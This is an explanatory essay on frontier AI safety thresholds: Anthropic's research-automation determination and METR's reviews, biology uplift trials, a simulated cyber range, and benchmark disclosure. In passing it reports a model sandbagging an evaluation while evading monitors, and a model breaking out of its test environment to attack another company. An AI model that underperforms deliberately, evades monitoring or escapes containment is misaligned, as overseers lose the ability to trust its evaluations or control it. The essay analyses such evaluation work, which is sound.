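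Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to analyse the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. The company had already promised such an analysis for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic moved the threshold only to avoid its consequences. Acting as if a model has reached a threshold is a good solution when a company cannot tell whether it has.

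The consequences of reaching a threshold changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. If it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it still promises to delay until it can show the same. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either condition applied.

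The July revision to the threshold took effect on the 8th. Anthropic's next risk report, published in mid-August, assessed its models as of 15 July, a week later. The change is defensible, because if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the old pace without accelerating. But the change also excludes some cases in which AI already does a large share of the research, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

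### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

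The August report again rated the risk as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident this time because models had saturated its best tests based on research tasks. Anthropic therefore relied more on other signs of acceleration, and its public and private accounts of these differed in tone. In public, it said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

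The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could hardly have guessed that one of the company's own indicators was within 2% of the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so a company that reports only whether it is above or below the threshold leaves out the most useful information.

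METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### Twice as fast?

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on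 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
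| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row, read loosely as odds, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. To explain the lower figure in the third row, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

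The evidence for acceleration was also stronger with unreleased models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from the released models alone that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. An outsider using public scores might therefore have missed much of the acceleration, even with carefully chosen statistics. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they chose their analysis to produce one.

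The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed perhaps 80%, and called this very uncertain. If both central figures are right, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would still be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace expected without much AI assistance and the fastest extended pace it has observed without it. On these figures, observed progress falls clearly short on the first comparison, at about 1.6 times, and slightly short on the second, at 1.9 times.

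The choice of baseline could make the estimated speed-up too low or too high. AI may already have contributed to research during METR's baseline period, in which case the pace without it was slower and the true speed-up is larger. But new methods can also accelerate progress without automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3. A baseline from the years before reasoning models would make the speed-up in 2026 look larger, but more of it would come from causes other than automation.

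Ajeya Cotra (2026) read the evidence differently, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The policy's wording partly supports her, because the company needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling, and a trend that has almost reached 2 and is still accelerating is a good reason to expect one.

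Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against the purpose of the threshold, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR published a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

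### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its most important statements about the threshold appeared in documents for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met.

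Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 published a day earlier, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the determination concerned the direction of the company's research.

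Acting on expectations makes sense for a safety policy. Benchmarks reflect faster research only after it has produced a model, so a company that waits for a clear trend will strengthen its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it kept out of METR's assessment. The same wording also makes a threshold easy to avoid, because a developer that doesn't want to cross it can forecast less acceleration.

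Anthropic's incentives were unusual in the month of its announcement, so the announcement may not show that the incentive to stay below a threshold is weak. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company planned to go public later in November, possibly in the largest share offering ever. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors might therefore welcome news that the process had begun. A company selling shares also runs a legal risk if it hides something this important.

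Crossing the threshold also had lighter consequences than it would have had under the original policy, and it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish its progress subject to outside review. Some of this work was already under way. A company can more easily admit that it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are light, but light consequences also do less to reduce the risk.

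### Who decides

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI relies on advice from a group of its own leaders. Critics object that the people who benefit from continued development both write the threshold and decide whether a model has reached it. The critique of OpenAI's red line adds that in the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which the company named no outside evaluators. It recommends that independent bodies make the decision, using criteria fixed in advance. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold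 worked.

The developers reply that they had little evidence to work from when they wrote their early thresholds. OpenAI notes that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before models approached the abilities it covered. Anthropic describes its first threshold for autonomous models as a stopgap, and later decided that the abilities it had named did not require stronger safeguards. Companies should change thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic's public log of changes makes its revisions easy to follow. But the lack of evidence in 2023 doesn't justify letting a company revise a threshold just as its models approach it. If Anthropic had judged its July models by both the old wording and the new, readers could have seen whether the revision affected the result.

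Outside evaluators can help, depending on what they may see and publish. Anthropic's policy requires an external review whenever a risk report covers models beyond the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The main terms are:

- Reviewers get the report within a week of the board, with nothing removed except for legal reasons.
- Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic.
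- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the reviewers.
- Reviewers publish their findings, including any criticism of Anthropic and of its redactions, but may not disclose confidential information.

The terms of METR's autumn assessment were broadly similar. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. In October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic would not be able to veto their reports but could make narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators that let it redact confidential information and request publication delays.

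Such access makes it harder to hide weak elicitation or a convenient baseline, because the evaluator can see results the company left out. METR found the 1.97 figure this way. But the evaluators work by invitation and have no power to declare a threshold crossed. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the redacted evidence without the company's permission.

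## Expert comparisons in biological and cyber risk tests

A company can observe whether AI speeds up its own research, but it can't test biological and cyber risk by letting a model help build a pathogen or attack a power company. It has to use substitutes. Exams test whether a model answers questions as well as experts do. Uplift trials measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. Simulations test whether a model can complete a whole harmful task in an isolated setting.

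| Measure | Who does the work | Compared with | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | The model | Experts answering the same questions | Novices may not know what to ask, or be able to carry out the advice |
| Uplift trial | A person with the model | Similar people with only the internet | Most of the people may still fail |
| Simulation | The model | Often nobody | The real target may be harder |

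These measures can give different results for the same model. An exam question includes the details that an expert thought relevant, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. Biology also requires manual skill. In a cyberattack, the model can type the commands itself, so the gap between knowledge and action is much smaller.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. The human baseline was unusually demanding because each virologist answered questions matched to their speciality and could use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, as METR (2026) notes in a commentary on biology trials.

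The experts' low average partly reflects the scoring. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. If every question had five statements and each judgment were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 85% correctly would score about 44%. The model scored twice the experts' average, but its lead on individual statements could be much smaller. It still outscored nearly all the experts on their own subjects.

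Novices can also do well on such tests when they can consult a language model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, and 47 with programming experience did the coding tasks. Participants with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The samples were small, and none of the tasks required handling lab equipment.

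### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research group Active Site tested whether that advantage carries over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off.

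The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Even if AI doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect more than half the time.

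A study too small to detect a difference can benefit an AI company, because the company can then claim that its model gives novices no dangerous help. Small studies could also benefit the company under Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity in translation.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, with its largest lead in growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%). That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group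 had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps.

The usual explanation for such a result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing. But the models' advice was also often wrong, according to a study of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The study, reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also found that models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice. The participants seem to have noticed the errors. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

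The trial is therefore better evidence about the models of mid-2025 than about current ones. Better advice may not raise the completion rate much if manual skill is the next obstacle, and only another laboratory trial could show whether it does. A trial of novices also cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists, who might be able to do far more harm with a little assistance.

### How much uplift is too much?

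Anyone using a trial to rule out dangerous uplift must first decide how large an effect would be dangerous, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. The interval for the main result ends at 2.62, which would rule out a fivefold increase in novices' success but not a twofold one. A developer that chose the limit after seeing the data could therefore reach either conclusion.

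In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. These estimates are judgments, but they connect a trial result to the harm that a threshold is supposed to prevent.

Developers have sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because they could not show that it hadn't been. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards for this reason. In Anthropic's trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so the trial measured something closer to the computer-based tasks than to Active Site's laboratory tasks. Two months later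 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could give novices the kind of help that threshold describes.

A "High" rating reached in this way doesn't prove that a model has the relevant ability. Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder, because a low score may result from poor elicitation or from the model deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without monitors detecting it, though OpenAI found this when testers used adversarial instructions to push it to evade monitoring, not in ordinary use.

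### A simulated company network

Cyber evaluators can test a model on the whole task, because attacking an isolated computer network is much safer than making a pathogen. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such networks, called cyber ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute designed it with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a weak route deliberately left for a model to find, but Zero Energy does not.

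In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute announced on 1 December that both models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
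| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%. But every run used the same network, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model would break into a different one.

The test conditions made the attack easier in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring what a model can do rather than what the public can get it to do. The network had automated security controls but no defenders watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they began roughly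 where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The next version will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may also understate its ability, since the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

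### A "Critical" rating without a human baseline

The institute said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra's results in early tests were strong enough that it could not rule out that level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

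- Without human intervention, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

Neither condition compares the model with people. "Without human intervention" describes only how independently the model works. OpenAI's "High" threshold for research automation does use a comparison group, mid-career research engineers. An absolute standard avoids arguments about which people to choose, and it suits cyber risk because the damage from an attack doesn't depend on whether a professional could have done it faster.

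However, the rating then depends on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that experts supervised and checked OpenAI's tests but could not contribute research ideas. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could threaten real systems but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Both findings may be right, because the evaluators used different targets. A company that wanted a lower rating could still choose a stricter definition of "hardened".

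Zero Energy is an intermediate case because it follows many standard defensive practices but has no defenders. The AI Security Institute cannot quantify how much harder it is than an earlier range, The Last Ones, which a Claude model first completed in April. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Timing several professional testers on Zero Energy, from the same starting point and with the same tools, would give readers a better sense of its difficulty, even if the rating itself stayed absolute.

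Some news reports made their own human comparison, claiming that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. The institute spent those five months designing, building and securing the network, and Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. The five hours were also the model's fastest run, not a typical one.

Uplift is harder to separate from the model's own ability in cyber than in biology. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments with hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. Most novices and many technically skilled people could not solve the harder ones, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. Users without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents, which do the work themselves. RAND adds that AI may also strengthen defenders, which tests of attack alone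 don't measure.

### What developers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, would make such comparisons easier to judge. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies contributed advice. For a human baseline, the standard calls on developers to describe the participants, report the human results with suitable statistics, and explain how the people's test differed from the model's. Developers should also describe how they got people to perform at their best, since tired or badly paid experts make the model look better.

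Under the standard, developers who justify having no human baseline should also offer another point of comparison. The standard does not cover cyber tests, though its creators think it could be extended to them. If it were, the institute would have to explain why Zero Energy has no human baseline, but it could use GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as the other comparison.

Developers should also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions before the test. Registering them in advance would prevent developers from choosing between a twofold and a fivefold limit after seeing the results. They should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and any serious disagreement about the results. If publishing the details could help an attacker, an independent body can review them and publish a statement about them.

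STREAM covers only how developers report a test, so a company could follow every rule and still report a weak evaluation. Its main criteria apply to benchmarks, and it gives only preliminary guidance for uplift trials. It mentions Anthropic's trial of weapons planning as an example of potentially valuable evidence that may be of limited use if outsiders cannot examine the method.

### Disclosure when a benchmark decides compliance

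Even a well-designed benchmark gets less informative as models improve and its questions leak. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a simple model. A system's score is

s = q + ξ + ε / B

where *q* is its true ability, ξ is systematic bias, such as the effect of leaked questions, and ε is random error. *B* is the benchmark's validity, so if *B* halves, the random part of the error doubles. Each question contributes to *B* in proportion to

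φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and φ is largest when θ equals *c*. The last factor, *z*, ranges from 0 for a question developers could not have prepared for to 1 for a fully exposed one. A question of ideal difficulty with *z* at 0.5 has lost half its value. These formulas are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show why a benchmark's age matters, because *c* and *z* both tend to rise with time.

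OpenAI ran into both problems when it tested Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that some of the material had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results made the case for a "Critical" rating much stronger than the perfect score alone would have.

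Contamination usually raises scores, so it makes a model look more dangerous on a test of harmful abilities and safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. A company therefore has more reason to tolerate contamination in the refusal test.

Esposito and Zhang argue that a benchmark loses its value when its questions are published, but that publishing its procedures protects it. They recommend keeping the pool of questions secret and renewing it, making the procedures public, and putting the benchmark under independent governance. For a benchmark used to decide whether a company complies with a regulation, this would mean disclosing its design, its age and the checks for contamination, but not its questions. A regulator could then, for example, discount a score if the questions were older than the model's training data.
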